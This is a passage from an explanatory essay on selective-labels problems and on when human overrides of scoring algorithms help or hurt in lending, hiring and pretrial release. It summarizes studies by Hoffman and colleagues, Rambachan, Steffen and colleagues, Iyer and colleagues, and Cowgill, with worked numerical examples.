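A bank that trains a new model on its officers' past loans estimates how often applicants default *given that an officer approved them*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes this from the default risk of all applicants with the same recorded facts, including those an officer would reject. The bank needs the second estimate if the model will decide alone.

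Suppose 100 applicants have missed payments on their credit files. An officer talks to all of them and approves 20 who fell behind during an illness and have since recovered. One of the 20 defaults. Of the 80 rejected applicants, 24 would have defaulted. The true default rate for applicants with missed payments is 25%, but the bank's data show 5%, because they include outcomes only for the 20 approved applicants and leave out what the officer learned from talking to them. A model trained on these data would treat missed payments as nearly harmless and recommend lending to all 100.

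If officers always refuse a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no outcomes for that group. Many statistical corrections assume that everyone had some chance of acceptance, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this is rarely reasonable when experts agree on the easy refusals. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that corrections also tend to assume that the recorded facts explain the past decisions. If the officers knew more than the file shows, researchers can usually give only a range for how well an algorithm would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for some error measures. It gets exact answers only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of applicant had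 some chance of acceptance.

Retraining a model doesn't by itself make up for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the loans the model had approved. The estimated bad rate among future approvals, based on accepted loans, was about 1.4%, but the true rate was about 21%.

### Comparing lenient and strict officers

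Some of the missing outcomes are available if officers differ in how many people they approve. Suppose a bank sends applicants to two officers as if at random, perhaps by giving each new file to whoever is free. Each officer gets 1,000 applicants who score above the cutoff, so every refusal is a high-side override:

| Officer | Approved | Defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 70 | 100 |
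| Strict | 700 | 30 | 300 |

Chance aside, both officers' groups contain the same number of people who would default if given a loan, so the bank can use the lenient officer's loans to learn about the strict officer's refusals. Of the lenient officer's 1,000 applicants, 70 defaulted and another 100 were refused, so between 70 and 170 would default if all were given loans. The same range applies to the strict officer's group. Since 30 of the applicants she approved defaulted, between 40 and 140 of the 300 she refused would have, or 13% to 47%. The break-even default rate is 10%, so she was right on average to refuse them, although many of them may have been good borrowers.

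The bank can also compare the two officers' profits directly. The lenient officer's loans earned $200,000 and the strict officer's earned $400,000. Both groups of applicants contain equally many people who would repay, so the strict officer, who made 670 good loans to the lenient officer's 830, turned away 160 more of these people. D'Amour explains a general version of this result, by Ben-Michael and colleagues. In a randomized trial of two processes in which people make the final decisions, such as officers with and without a model's advice, researchers can calculate the difference in errors exactly. They can't do this for a model acting alone, because it may accept people whom both groups of officers refused.

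Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method tests a score against the strict officer. It takes the lenient officer's 900 approvals and removes the 200 with the worst scores, which leaves 700, as many as the strict officer approved. If 20 of those 700 defaulted, the score did better than the strict officer, who had 30 defaults. The method can't test an approval rate above the lenient officer's 90%. It also leaves out the 100 people he refused, even if the score would have accepted some of them, so the result measures how the score performs on applicants he has already screened.

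Economists often use the assignment to an officer as an instrumental variable, something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Here, the lenient officer makes 200 more loans than the strict one and has 40 more defaults, so the marginal loans default at a rate of 20%. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) applies the same idea to recruiters who screen résumés.

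The 20% is meaningful only if the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer approves. Suppose the lenient officer cares about income and the strict officer cares about past repayment. He might then approve 300 people she would refuse and refuse 100 she would approve. The net difference is still 200 loans and 40 defaults, but 20% is not the default rate of any actual group. *Multi margin selection in leniency designs* argues that decision-makers often differ in this way, so they can't be ranked on a single scale from strict to lenient. The range of 13% to 47% is valid even if the officers differ in this way.

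Even when the condition holds, the estimate covers only applicants on whom the officers disagree. Dominitz and Manski consider such averages irrelevant to decisions. That seems too harsh when a bank is deciding whether to make its lenient officers stricter, since those are the applicants it would start rejecting. But the estimate provides little information about the people both officers refuse.

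These comparisons fail if the officers get different kinds of applicants. Branch officers serve their own neighborhoods, senior officers often handle larger or harder applications, and store managers recruit from local labor markets. A bank can check whether incomes and scores look alike across officers, but it can't check for differences that the file doesn't record. The comparisons also require that officers affect default only by approving or refusing applicants. If a lenient officer charges higher rates or phones borrowers who fall behind, his default rate reflects those practices as well as his choice of borrowers.

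### Rambachan's test for prediction mistakes

Researchers can sometimes use a range of possible values for the missing outcomes to show that an officer is making mistakes and that private information doesn't explain her decisions. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, looks for misrankings, in which a group the decision-maker accepted turned out to be riskier than the highest possible risk for a group she rejected.

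Suppose an officer approves some applicants with short credit histories, and 14% of them default. A comparison with more lenient officers shows that at most 9% of the applicants with long histories whom she refuses would have defaulted. If she judged risk accurately and approved everyone below some limit, the approved applicants in every group would average below that limit and the refused applicants above it. Here the limit would have to be both above 14% and below 9%, which is impossible, so nothing she learned by talking with applicants can explain the two rates. She would have fewer defaults if she approved more people with long histories and fewer with short ones.

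She might, however, have a stricter limit for people with long histories, because she likes them less or thinks they need the money less. The researcher must therefore assume that some characteristics affect only her estimate of the risk. Her limit can still vary with other characteristics, such as race, if the test compares only applicants of the same race. Rambachan proves that without this assumption, any pattern of decisions is consistent with good judgment, as long as the decision-maker could have had useful private information. The same is true if the researcher puts no limits on what the rejected applicants' outcomes could have been. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of skill, but failing it is strong evidence of a mistake if the assumptions hold.

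Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges who decided between 2008 and 2013 whether to release defendants before trial. A judge can see whether a defendant returns to court only if that person is released, just as a lender can see repayment only on approved loans. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes, mainly because they responded too little to the differences between defendants with very low and very high predicted risk.

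He then estimated the effect of replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's, using a worst-case measure that weighs missed court dates against detentions. Replacing only their decisions about defendants with very low or very high predicted risk did at least as well as the judges and up to 20% better. Replacing all of their decisions could do up to 25% worse, depending on the weights. If loan officers make similar mistakes, a bank might do better to restrict overrides for applicants with very high or very low scores and leave officers discretion near the cutoff.

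## Personnel records: managers who hired against a job test

In a 2018 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Hoffman and colleagues examined whether managers who more often overruled a job test ended up with better or worse hires. They used records from 15 firms showing applicants' test scores, managers' choices and how long each hire stayed. They could also follow some applicants whom a manager passed over but the firm later hired, so they observed a few of the outcomes that are usually missing because of selective labels.

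### The test and the firms

The test's vendor does not let Hoffman and colleagues name the job, but they compare it to data entry, call-center work and grading standardized tests. Each worker does essentially one task, alone. Applicants spend 30 to 60 minutes answering questions about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely reactions to problems at work, and they try out part of the job. An algorithm then rates them green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). The vendor builds the algorithm by checking which answers were associated with good results among earlier workers, with staying in the job as a key result. In the sample, 48% of applicants scored green, 32% yellow and 20% red.

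The managers were recruiters in human-resources departments, who generally didn't supervise the people they hired. They saw an applicant's color-coded test score but not the detailed results on personality or reasoning. The firms encouraged them to use the score, and some had policies against hiring low scorers, but managers still had a lot of discretion to overrule it.

Hoffman and colleagues have data on about 266,000 hires, two-thirds of them from before the firms introduced the test. The data from after its introduction cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

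The main measure of a good hire is job tenure, because these firms struggle to keep workers. Half leave within 99 days, even though the first weeks are paid training. Among workers who had left by the end of the data, those rated green had stayed 122 days on average, those rated yellow 110 and those rated red 92. The gaps would probably have been wider if the firms had hired at random, since managers presumably chose the yellow and red applicants who impressed them in some other way.

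The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare changes in tenure at locations that had just adopted it with changes at locations that had not. Testing lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points, or about 26%, and raised the share of hires who stayed at least a year by 7.5 percentage points. The estimates control for local unemployment, year-to-year changes at each firm and existing trends at each location. All the firms chose to buy the test, so other employers might gain less.

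Press reports often give a gain of 15%, a figure from an early draft by Hoffman and colleagues. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* summarized that draft, and ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You* repeated its findings for recruiters. The 2017 version uses a method that accounts for the 21% of workers who still had their jobs when the data ended. Its estimate from completed jobs alone is about 14%.

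### Counting exceptions

A manager with 20 places to fill and only five green applicants has to hire some yellow ones. A simple count of yellow and red hires would therefore combine the hires she had to make with those she chose to make against the test. The exception rate is meant to separate the two.

Hoffman and colleagues first define a pool as everyone a manager could have hired at one location in one month, which includes anyone who had applied in the last four months and was still waiting. When the manager hires a yellow, each green she leaves unhired counts as one exception. When she hires a red, each unhired green or yellow counts as one. The exception rate is

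[(yellows hired × greens not hired) + (reds hired × greens and yellows not hired)] / maximum possible exceptions

The maximum is the number she would make if she hired the same number of people in the worst order, with all the reds first, then the yellows, then the greens.

Suppose 5 greens, 3 yellows and 2 reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires 2 greens and 1 yellow:

| | Green | Yellow | Red |
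|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Hired by the manager | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Not hired by the manager | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hired in the worst order | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Not hired in the worst order | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Her one yellow hire passed over 3 greens, so she made 3 exceptions. In the worst case, she would have hired one yellow and two reds. The yellow would have passed over 5 greens, and each red would have passed over 5 greens and 2 yellows, for a total of 5 + (2 × 7) = 19 exceptions. Her exception rate is 3/19, or about 0.16. If she had chosen three applicants at random, she would have made about 7 exceptions on average, for a rate of 0.38.

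The rate depends on how many better-scoring people the manager passed over for each hire, as well as on the share of hires who were exceptions, which is one in three in this example.

At the 15 firms, the average pool had 260 applicants and the average exception rate was 22%. About 86% of hires came from pools where the manager made fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced, so most managers gave the test some weight. Managers' exception rates varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

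### How long the hires stayed

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who worked at the same location and hired from similar pools. Workers stayed about 6% less time when the manager who hired them had an exception rate one standard deviation higher. Completed jobs lasted an average of 116 days after testing began, so 6% is about a week. Tenure differed by about 15% between the hires of managers at the 10th and 90th percentiles for exceptions.

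The 6% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 11%. Hoffman and colleagues also measured exceptions in three other ways, such as comparing a manager's choices with random hiring. With all their controls included, two of these measures gave losses of 6% and 7%, but the third gave only 1.5%, which could easily be chance.

It helps that the recruiters rarely supervise their hires and so have little chance to drive them away once they start work, unlike a loan officer who deals with borrowers after approval. A recruiter could still oversell the job beforehand.

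The gain from introducing the test was also smaller where managers overruled it more. Testing lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 0.09, or 10%, where the rate was one standard deviation higher. Overruling the test may not have caused this difference, because managers who already knew a lot about applicants would both overrule the test more and gain less from it. The result disappears under one of the alternative measures of exceptions when all the controls are included.

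The most direct evidence on individual exceptions comes from applicants who were passed over and hired later. Suppose a manager hires a red applicant in March and passes over a green one, whom the firm hires in April. If the manager had a good reason to prefer the red applicant, that worker should stay at least as long as the green one. But passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer.

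Greens whom managers passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out that they stayed equally long, or that the yellows stayed slightly longer. In an average pool, managers hired 18% of the yellows and 8% of the reds, which suggests that they hired between three and four yellows for every red. The clearest evidence of bad exceptions therefore concerns red hires, the less common kind.

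Reds also had shorter tenure when the manager made many exceptions, while the tenure of greens and yellows barely changed with the exception rate. Managers who make many exceptions may be especially poor at choosing among reds, or their red applicants may be weaker. Either way, a firm would have a better case for restricting exceptions for reds first than for yellows. Rambachan's results for judges also supported restricting decisions at the extremes first.

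The comparison with passed-over applicants has its own selection problem. It includes only people whom the firm eventually hired and who still wanted the job a month or more later. Green applicants whom the firm never hired might not have stayed as long.

### Refused offers and weak pools

The data include hires but not job offers. If a green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow applicant, the manager appears to have made an exception even though she followed the test. This could bias the results if green applicants turn down offers more often at times when workers also quit sooner, for instance because other employers nearby are hiring.

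Hoffman and colleagues reply that the average manager hired from 18 pools, so chance refusals should mostly even out, and that their estimates take account of local unemployment. They also repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, which supplied 84% of hires. Managers are less likely to have run out of willing green applicants in these pools, so the main result should have weakened if false exceptions explained it. Instead, the loss of tenure per standard deviation rose to about 11%.

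This answer is fairly good, but it doesn't cover a manager whose job offers are always refused more often than her colleagues' offers. For example, she might fill night shifts, which green applicants with other options would turn down and other workers would soon leave.

The greens in a particular pool may also have been unusually weak. A manager who noticed this in interviews would be right to hire yellows, but her hires might still leave sooner than the location's usual hires. Averaging over many pools reduces this problem too. And if the greens were weak, those hired later should have left sooner than the yellows and reds hired ahead of them, but on average they did not.

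Some of those green applicants may have started later because they were unavailable, not because managers passed them over. If late starters are more reliable workers, for example because they are leaving another job, the comparison would be unfair to the exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues found no reliable difference in tenure between people who started in the month they applied and people with the same color rating who started one to three months later.

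The researchers also checked whether the test might work only at some locations, which would mean managers elsewhere were right to ignore it. Greens tended to stay longer than yellows, and yellows longer than reds, whether a location's exception rate, unemployment rate or average tenure was high or low.

### Tenure and productivity

A manager might hire someone who will leave the job early because that person will work faster. Hoffman and colleagues could test this at six of the firms, which recorded output per hour, such as the number of calls a worker handled. Workers averaged 8.4 units per hour. Those hired by a manager whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation higher produced 0.11 fewer units per hour, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate rules out a benefit of more than about 0.08 units, or 1% of average output.

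So managers do not seem to have accepted shorter tenure in exchange for faster work. But the output data cover only about a quarter of hires and do not measure the quality of the work. There is also no sign that the test predicts output. Output was 8.4 for greens, 8.3 for yellows and 9.2 for reds, with no meaningful differences after adjusting for the firm. Since the vendor designed the test largely to reduce turnover, judging managers by tenure gives the test an advantage it would not have if the firms cared mainly about output.

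Neither measure includes the firm's loss from leaving a job unfilled. A manager at the test vendor told Hoffman and colleagues that recruiters always have targets for filling jobs, such as 20 new hires by March 1, and often have targets for short-term tenure. A recruiter who hires an applicant rated yellow because he can start on Monday may be doing what her firm asked. If filling the job quickly is worth more than an extra week of tenure, the exception was a good one, although it would count against her in this study.

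### Would a ban have worked better?

All the managers could overrule the test, and the study compares those who did so often with those who did so less. The study did not randomly assign discretion. On average, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Under the study's model, this pattern means that bias or mistakes explain at least some of the exceptions.

Many individual exceptions could still have been right, and managers who frequently made exceptions could even have done better than the test alone. Suppose a firm that hired strictly by the test's color ratings would get workers who stay 110 days on average. One manager makes a few well-judged exceptions and gets 118 days. Another has the same information but also favors her friends, and gets 112. Her favoritism makes her results worse than the first manager's, but banning exceptions would still shorten average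 tenure by 2 days among her hires and 8 among her colleague's. If strict hiring produced 115 days instead, the firm would gain by restricting the second manager and lose by restricting the first. The study does not estimate average tenure under strict hiring, because none of the firms required managers to follow the test.

In the draft, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that firms could hire better workers by limiting managers' discretion. In the published abstract, they say only that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes, and not solely because they know more. They now suggest that firms consider limiting discretion, particularly for managers who make many exceptions, or give managers more feedback on how their hires turn out. The evidence supports only the weaker, published conclusion.

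### Managers' judgment in skilled jobs

Interviews may reveal more about applicants for complex jobs, or for jobs that depend on teamwork, than about applicants for data entry. A manager who will supervise the new worker may also know better who would fit in, and will see her own hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues therefore warn against applying their results to all firms. They cite Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals provide useful information that CVs and other quantitative measures miss.

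Kahn also co-wrote a study that gives a more favorable picture of managers' discretion. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2017) uses records from a Scandinavian service firm with about 13,000 mostly well-educated workers, whose supervisors rate them each year. Some supervisors gave much higher ratings than others to similar workers. Their teams also did better on objective measures of performance, and the firm paid these supervisors more. Frederiksen and colleagues conclude that the differences in ratings come at least partly from how well supervisors manage, not only from how lenient they are. They contrast this with the hiring study and suggest that the value of managers' subjective judgments depends on the setting.

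The two studies can't be compared directly, because the supervisors were rating people they already worked with and had no test score to overrule. A supervisor who gives high ratings may have a team that does well because she motivates it, which would not make her any better at picking strangers from an interview. The supervisor study is more useful as a warning against treating every difference between managers as bias. Frederiksen argues on LSE Business Review that forcing all supervisors to give the same spread of ratings can backfire, and that firms might do better to train them and leave them some flexibility.

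Teacher hiring in Mexico shows that discretion can also go badly in skilled work. Estrada (2019), in *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service*, compared teachers chosen by the teachers' union with teachers hired through a standardized exam. Students of the union's choices improved considerably less. Exam scores did not predict who would teach well, so they can't explain the gap. Unless the exam route attracted better candidates, the union must have been choosing worse teachers than a lottery would have. That is the extreme case in Frankel's theory, where the people a decision-maker likes most are the worst hires. But the union is an outside body with its own interests, and a school principal choosing her own staff might do better.

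Hoffman and Stanton (2025) conclude in their review of the field, *People, Practices, and Productivity*, that job tests can provide relevant information about candidates, but that economists know less about how firms make hiring decisions. To repeat the 15-firm comparison, researchers need to link test scores to managers' final choices, and even those with access to a test vendor may not be able to do this. For example, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines recommendations from one large vendor, pymetrics, without information on how managers at its client companies used them to decide whom to hire.

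## Bank records: loan officers' overrides and soft information

Some banks have loan officers record each override and the reason for it, information that was missing from the hiring records of Hoffman and colleagues' 15 firms. In an extreme case, officers at the German savings banks in Steffen, Puri and Rocholl's *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (2012) accepted about 98% of loan applications, although fewer than 82% passed the banks' rating.

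### Overrides at German savings banks

Of every 100 applicants, at least 18 failed the rating, but officers turned away only 2. Officers therefore approved at least 16 of those 18, a low-side override rate, as the OCC defines it, of nearly 90%. A poor rating at these banks seems to have mostly prompted an officer to look at the file, much like the "Maybe" pile Longhofer describes in mortgage lending.

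Officers used their discretion most for existing customers and for applicants of medium credit quality. They relied on soft information mainly for people with no credit history, such as younger customers, and relied mainly on hard information for customers with a history, including those who heavily used their credit lines. Overrides based on hard information don't require a person's judgment in the long run, because the bank could add the same facts to its rating or give them more weight.

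Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that loans approved on an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans. This result is fairly favorable to the officers, since many of the borrowers who received discretionary loans had ratings too low for approval.

It is less clear that the officers' insight explains this result. Suppose 5% of ordinary loans default and the rating predicts 10% for applicants below the cutoff. An officer refuses 11 out of 100 such applicants and lends to the other 89. For only 5% of the 89 to default, the 11 refused must include five or six of the ten future defaulters. Officers may be that good at spotting people who won't repay. But the rating may have exaggerated the risk below its cutoff, in which case officers could have approved almost everyone and still had few defaults, without special insight. The loans' default rates could also have differed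 by too little for the data to show.

Selective labels are a minor problem here, at least for judging the rating. Because only 2% of applicants were refused, the possible default rates for all applicants span only 2 points, compared with 40 points for the bank that refused 40%.

### Why discretion looks more useful at some lenders

Thomas Mosk reports in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on banking* (2014), that a bank's private information about small firms helps explain its loan officers' discretionary lending decisions. The thesis draws on internal bank records that he collected by hand. Its last chapter, written with Hans Degryse, José Liberti and Steven Ongena, studies how banks use soft information to monitor small firms.

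Private information could explain officers' decisions without improving them, so whether their discretion helps to predict default is a separate question. The German result doesn't settle it, because Steffen and colleagues compare discretionary loans with other loans. If officers pick the best of the poorly rated applicants, their choices help to predict default, even though the loans they approve may perform the same as other loans.

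The value of soft information may depend on the type of borrower. In a 2015 working paper, Simon Cornée studied 389 small loans from a French social bank, mostly to social enterprises about which little public information exists. Soft information, especially on the quality of management, improved the prediction of default. Cornée compared his results with earlier studies and concluded that soft information is worth more, relative to hard information, when a borrower is more opaque. Even at this bank, the benefit was only moderate after he subtracted the cost of collecting the information. A lender making small loans to salaried workers with long credit files would probably gain less.

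A longer relationship with a borrower can increase or reduce what a loan officer adds to the bank's model. An officer who has known a shopkeeper for ten years has seen how she handles a bad season, but by then the bank also has ten years of her account records. If the model uses those records well, the officer may have little to add.

The score may also include the officer's opinion already, as at the bank that Filomeni and colleagues studied. A study of such a bank could find that overrides add nothing, even though the officer's judgment was useful earlier in the process.

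Borrowers may also choose a bank by how willing its officers are to consider their explanations, a possibility that Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012) examine in *Does Discretion in Lending Increase Bank Risk?* If shopkeepers with weak accounts but a good explanation go to a bank that allows many overrides, its overrides will turn out well partly because of who applies there. A competitor that copied the policy might not attract the same applicants.

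### How researchers measure soft information

Miao Liu studied a large Chinese lender to small businesses, where loan officers look at a borrower's accounting reports and then gather soft information by phone. Researchers usually can't observe what an officer learned in such a call, so they look for something that should vary with it.

Distance is one such measure, since an officer can more easily visit a nearby firm and hear local gossip about it. Sumit Agarwal and Robert Hauswald (2010) studied small firms' loan applications to a large bank and found that nearby firms got credit more easily but paid higher interest rates than similar firms farther away. They argue that the bank knew more about nearby firms than its competitors did, so it could lend to good firms that other banks would hesitate over and charge them more because they had few alternatives. This advantage shrank with distance,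 which suggests that soft information is mainly local.

Filomeni and colleagues found that among firms with the same credit score, those applying to branches far from the office that approves loans got less credit than those applying to closer branches. This fits Stein's argument that soft information is hard to pass up a hierarchy, a problem that credit scoring did not solve here.

Distance is an indirect measure of what the officer knows, though. Competition and the cost of visiting a borrower also vary with distance, and either could explain a difference between near and far borrowers.

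A **regression residual** is the part of a decision left over after the researcher accounts for the hard information. Suppose a regression predicts an interest rate of 8% from a borrower's income, debts and credit score, but the officer charges 7%. The residual is −1 percentage point, and the researcher might infer that the officer knew something good about the borrower. The gap could equally come from a friendship, a borrower who bargained well, or a recorded fact missing from the researcher's data.

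*Rules versus discretion in loan rate setting* (2011) measures discretion by the unexplained variation in loan rates. It finds that discretion is most important for small, unsecured loans and for small, opaque firms, where soft information should be most valuable. But discretion is also more important when the firm is far from the lender and when the bank operates in a large, highly concentrated market. If soft information is mainly local, officers should know less about distant firms, so at least some of the unexplained variation probably comes from something else, such as the lender's bargaining power.

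The same study finds that discretion plays only a minor role in decisions to grant loans, whereas officers at the German savings banks reversed most of the rating's rejections. If officers use their discretion mainly to set prices, a bank that looks only at approvals could underestimate their influence.

**Words in officers' notes** provide a more direct measure. In *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman count expressions of judgment, such as "I think" and "I assess", in the notes that credit union employees wrote about a borrower in the 45 days before a loan, and divide the count by the total number of words. To validate the measure, they test whether loans with a higher share of these expressions later perform better, for instance whether the lender is less likely to write them off.

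Michael Minnis objects that such measures ignore whether the words are good or bad news. A note about a borrower's medical problems might explain a temporary setback or warn of a lasting one. He suggests simply using the length of the notes, which is a natural measure of how much the employees know and lets researchers keep borrowers with no notes. He also criticizes a measure based on how far a note's length differs from the expected length in either direction, because a one-word note could count as containing a lot of soft information.

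Longer notes can still lead to worse decisions. Campbell and colleagues argue that officers may misread soft information because they are distracted, have little experience with the task, or share an identity with the borrower. Agarwal and Ben-David found in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* that officers may also overlook unfavorable soft information when their pay depends on loan volume.

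### Amateur lenders who did better than a credit score

Researchers used Prosper, a website where individuals lend to strangers, to measure what lenders infer from soft information. Borrowers could ask for up to $25,000 and post a photograph and an explanation of why they needed the money. Lenders also saw verified facts such as past delinquencies, and a credit score category that usually covered 40 points, but not the exact score. They then bid to fund parts of the loan, and the bidding set its interest rate.

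Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues (2016), in *Screening Peers Softly*, had the exact scores and found that the interest rate predicted default 45% more accurately than those scores did. Within a category, lenders inferred about a third of the difference in creditworthiness that the exact score captured, and so charged borrowers at the top of a typical category 1.4 percentage points less than those at the bottom.

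The researchers also estimated how much of this came from photographs and text. They adjusted interest rates for every fact they could record as a number. Lenders couldn't see borrowers' exact credit scores, so if borrowers with higher scores still paid lower rates after this adjustment, lenders must have inferred the difference from the rest of the listing. Lenders did learn from the photographs and text, especially about borrowers in the lower credit categories.

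The most informative item outside the standard financial data was the highest interest rate the borrower was willing to pay. A borrower who names a low maximum risks getting no loan, which is worse for a weak borrower with few other sources of credit. A low maximum is therefore a more believable sign of creditworthiness than a promise to repay. The maximum rate is also a number, so a model could use it.

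Iyer and colleagues also compared the lenders with a harder benchmark, a statistical model that used all the standard financial information. The lenders were 87% as accurate as the model, which had an advantage because the researchers built it using the outcomes of the same loans. Still, the result shows that beating a general credit score doesn't prove people have information a good model lacks. The lenders had newer and more detailed hard information than a score alone. A median of 60 people also funded each loan, so many of their individual errors would have canceled out, an advantage that a single loan officer doesn't have.

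### Reproducing managers' adjustments with machine learning

If a loan officer's adjustments depend on knowledge only he has, a computer using the bank's files should predict them poorly. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) tested this in *Managers Versus Machines* with 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers of a large US commercial bank between 2010 and 2018.

The bank's scorecard gave each borrower a rating from 1 (low risk) to 15 (high risk). A manager then reviewed the file and set the final rating, which the bank used in its lending decisions. Managers changed ratings often, and sometimes by a lot, such as from 7 to 13. Most changes were toward higher risk, and most concerned borrowers in the middle of the scale.

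That is the opposite direction from the German officers' overrides, and the managers' incentives may help explain it. The American bank's loan officers find new business, and the bank judges them by the number of deals. Separate managers set the ratings, and the bank judges them by how much risk it takes on, so they have more reason to be cautious than generous.

Machine-learning models reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. The models relied mainly on financial variables, even when Harding and Vasconcelos removed the scorecard's rating from the inputs. Qualitative variables, especially the quality of the borrower's management, also mattered, but less.

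So most of what the managers did followed patterns that a model could learn from the files. Soft information could still have been useful, because the files included some of it in a form that a model could read, such as whether a company's management was good, which someone still had to judge. The accuracy figure may also slightly overstate how well the model would do with new customers. The bank rated the average customer about eight times, and if a customer's rating changes slowly, a model that has learned from earlier ratings can predict it more easily than a new customer's.

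The study also found that discretion varied between managers and between industries. An adjustment for industry may correct a scorecard that treats different businesses too much alike. A difference between two managers with similar borrowers looks more like personal taste, although one of them may know more. Discretion fell over the period, either because the scorecard improved or because managers came to rely on it more.

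Harding and Vasconcelos chose not to assess whether the adjustments were right. A model that copies managers with 95% accuracy will also copy most of their biases. A bank may have goals besides avoiding default, such as helping minority-owned businesses, so an adjustment that looks like a mistake when judged by default risk could serve another goal.

### Testing whether an adjustment reflects knowledge

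Costello, Down and Mehta point out that loan officers may depart from a score because of private information, competitive pressure or gut instinct. Officers might describe any of these as knowing the customer. A bank can test whether an officer does know the customer by checking whether the officer's adjustments predict repayment among borrowers with the same score.

Suppose three officers each mark some borrowers as safer than their score suggests and others as riskier, but the bank lends to all of them on the same terms. All the borrowers have a score of 630. The bank first compares default rates between the two groups, then repeats the comparison for borrowers who also match on every other fact in the file:

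| Officer | Same score: marked safer | Same score: marked riskier | Same file: marked safer | Same file: marked riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 14% | 6% | 14% |
| B | 6% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Officer A knows something that the file doesn't contain, and the bank should let him use it. Officer B has noticed facts in the file that the score doesn't account for, such as the borrower's industry. His adjustments are useful until the bank improves its model. Officer C's adjustments don't predict repayment, even if his reasons are sincere. If the borrowers he marked safer had defaulted more often than the others, his adjustments would be harmful.

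A loan officer can also have real information about a borrower and overreact to it. At a bank with a 15-point scale, where higher ratings mean more risk, borrowers whom an officer moved from 7 to 9 should default about as often as borrowers whom the scorecard rated 9 and officers left there. If they default only as often as the 8s, the officer noticed a real risk but overestimated it. The bank might then keep using the officer's information but limit the size of his adjustments.

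Selective labels make this test harder to run with real loans, because officers refuse many of the applicants they consider riskiest. An adjustment can also affect the outcome it is meant to predict. A borrower marked as risky may pay a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, or get a smaller loan, which makes it less likely.

Defaults may also be too rare to show whether one officer's adjustments help. Harding and Vasconcelos had only 359 in their data, a rate below 1%, partly because commercial lenders often renegotiate a troubled loan before it fails. With a default rate of 1%, two groups of 500 borrowers would have about five defaults each, and chance could easily produce seven in one group and three in the other. A bank would usually have to combine the records of many officers to learn whether their adjustments help, and even then it might not be able to tell which officers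 are like A and which like C.

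## Hiring experiments that change how much the algorithm decides

Every manager in the 15-firm study could overrule the test, so Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see what would have happened if hiring had followed the test results alone. An experiment can come closer to an answer by randomly removing people from some decisions.

### Interviewing people whom the screeners rejected

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, ran an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of past applications to predict from a résumé who would get a job offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored roughly 40,000 applicants, and about 800 met the cutoff of a 10% estimated chance of an offer.

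About half of the 800 candidates were chosen at random to go straight to interviews, and the rest went through the company's human screeners as usual. Interviewers did not know which candidates the algorithm had picked. The company made an offer to everyone who passed, so one candidate's success did not reduce another's chance of an offer.

About 50% of the candidates in the usual process got interviews, compared with 80% of those selected in the random draw (the other 20% withdrew). The 30-point difference consists of high-side overrides, which are candidates the algorithm would accept but the screeners would reject.

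Of these candidates, 37% passed their interviews, which works out to about 11 extra offers for every 100 people in the favored group. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. Lines of code are a crude measure, but the company did not reward employees for them, and colleagues reviewed each contribution.

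The productivity result is based on few people. The reported rates imply about 120 extra interviews, 44 offers and fewer than 40 hires. Cowgill's paper is also an unfinished draft, with some comparisons left blank.

The algorithm could add interviews but not block them. Screeners could still invite applicants below the cutoff, so the random draw did not test those overrides.

Cowgill also told screeners that the algorithm had recommended the candidates in the favored group, and asked whether they agreed. They did in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when screeners judged such candidates without knowing the recommendation. The screeners' ratings, from 1 to 5, helped predict who would pass an interview, but they did not improve the prediction once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's score. However, the screeners had only read the résumés, so they had little private information.

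Cowgill argues that an algorithm can do better than the screeners whose past choices supplied its data because those screeners are inconsistent. If most of them reject applicants from little-known colleges but a few let some through, the algorithm can learn how those applicants do in interviews. The gains in the experiment came mainly from candidates with unusual backgrounds, such as those with no referral or no previous experience, whom screeners had treated inconsistently in the past.

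### An algorithm that takes chances in order to learn

A company that always follows its algorithm would lose this accidental source of data, so Li and colleagues studied an algorithm designed to experiment. They used applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm, where screeners decide who gets a first interview.

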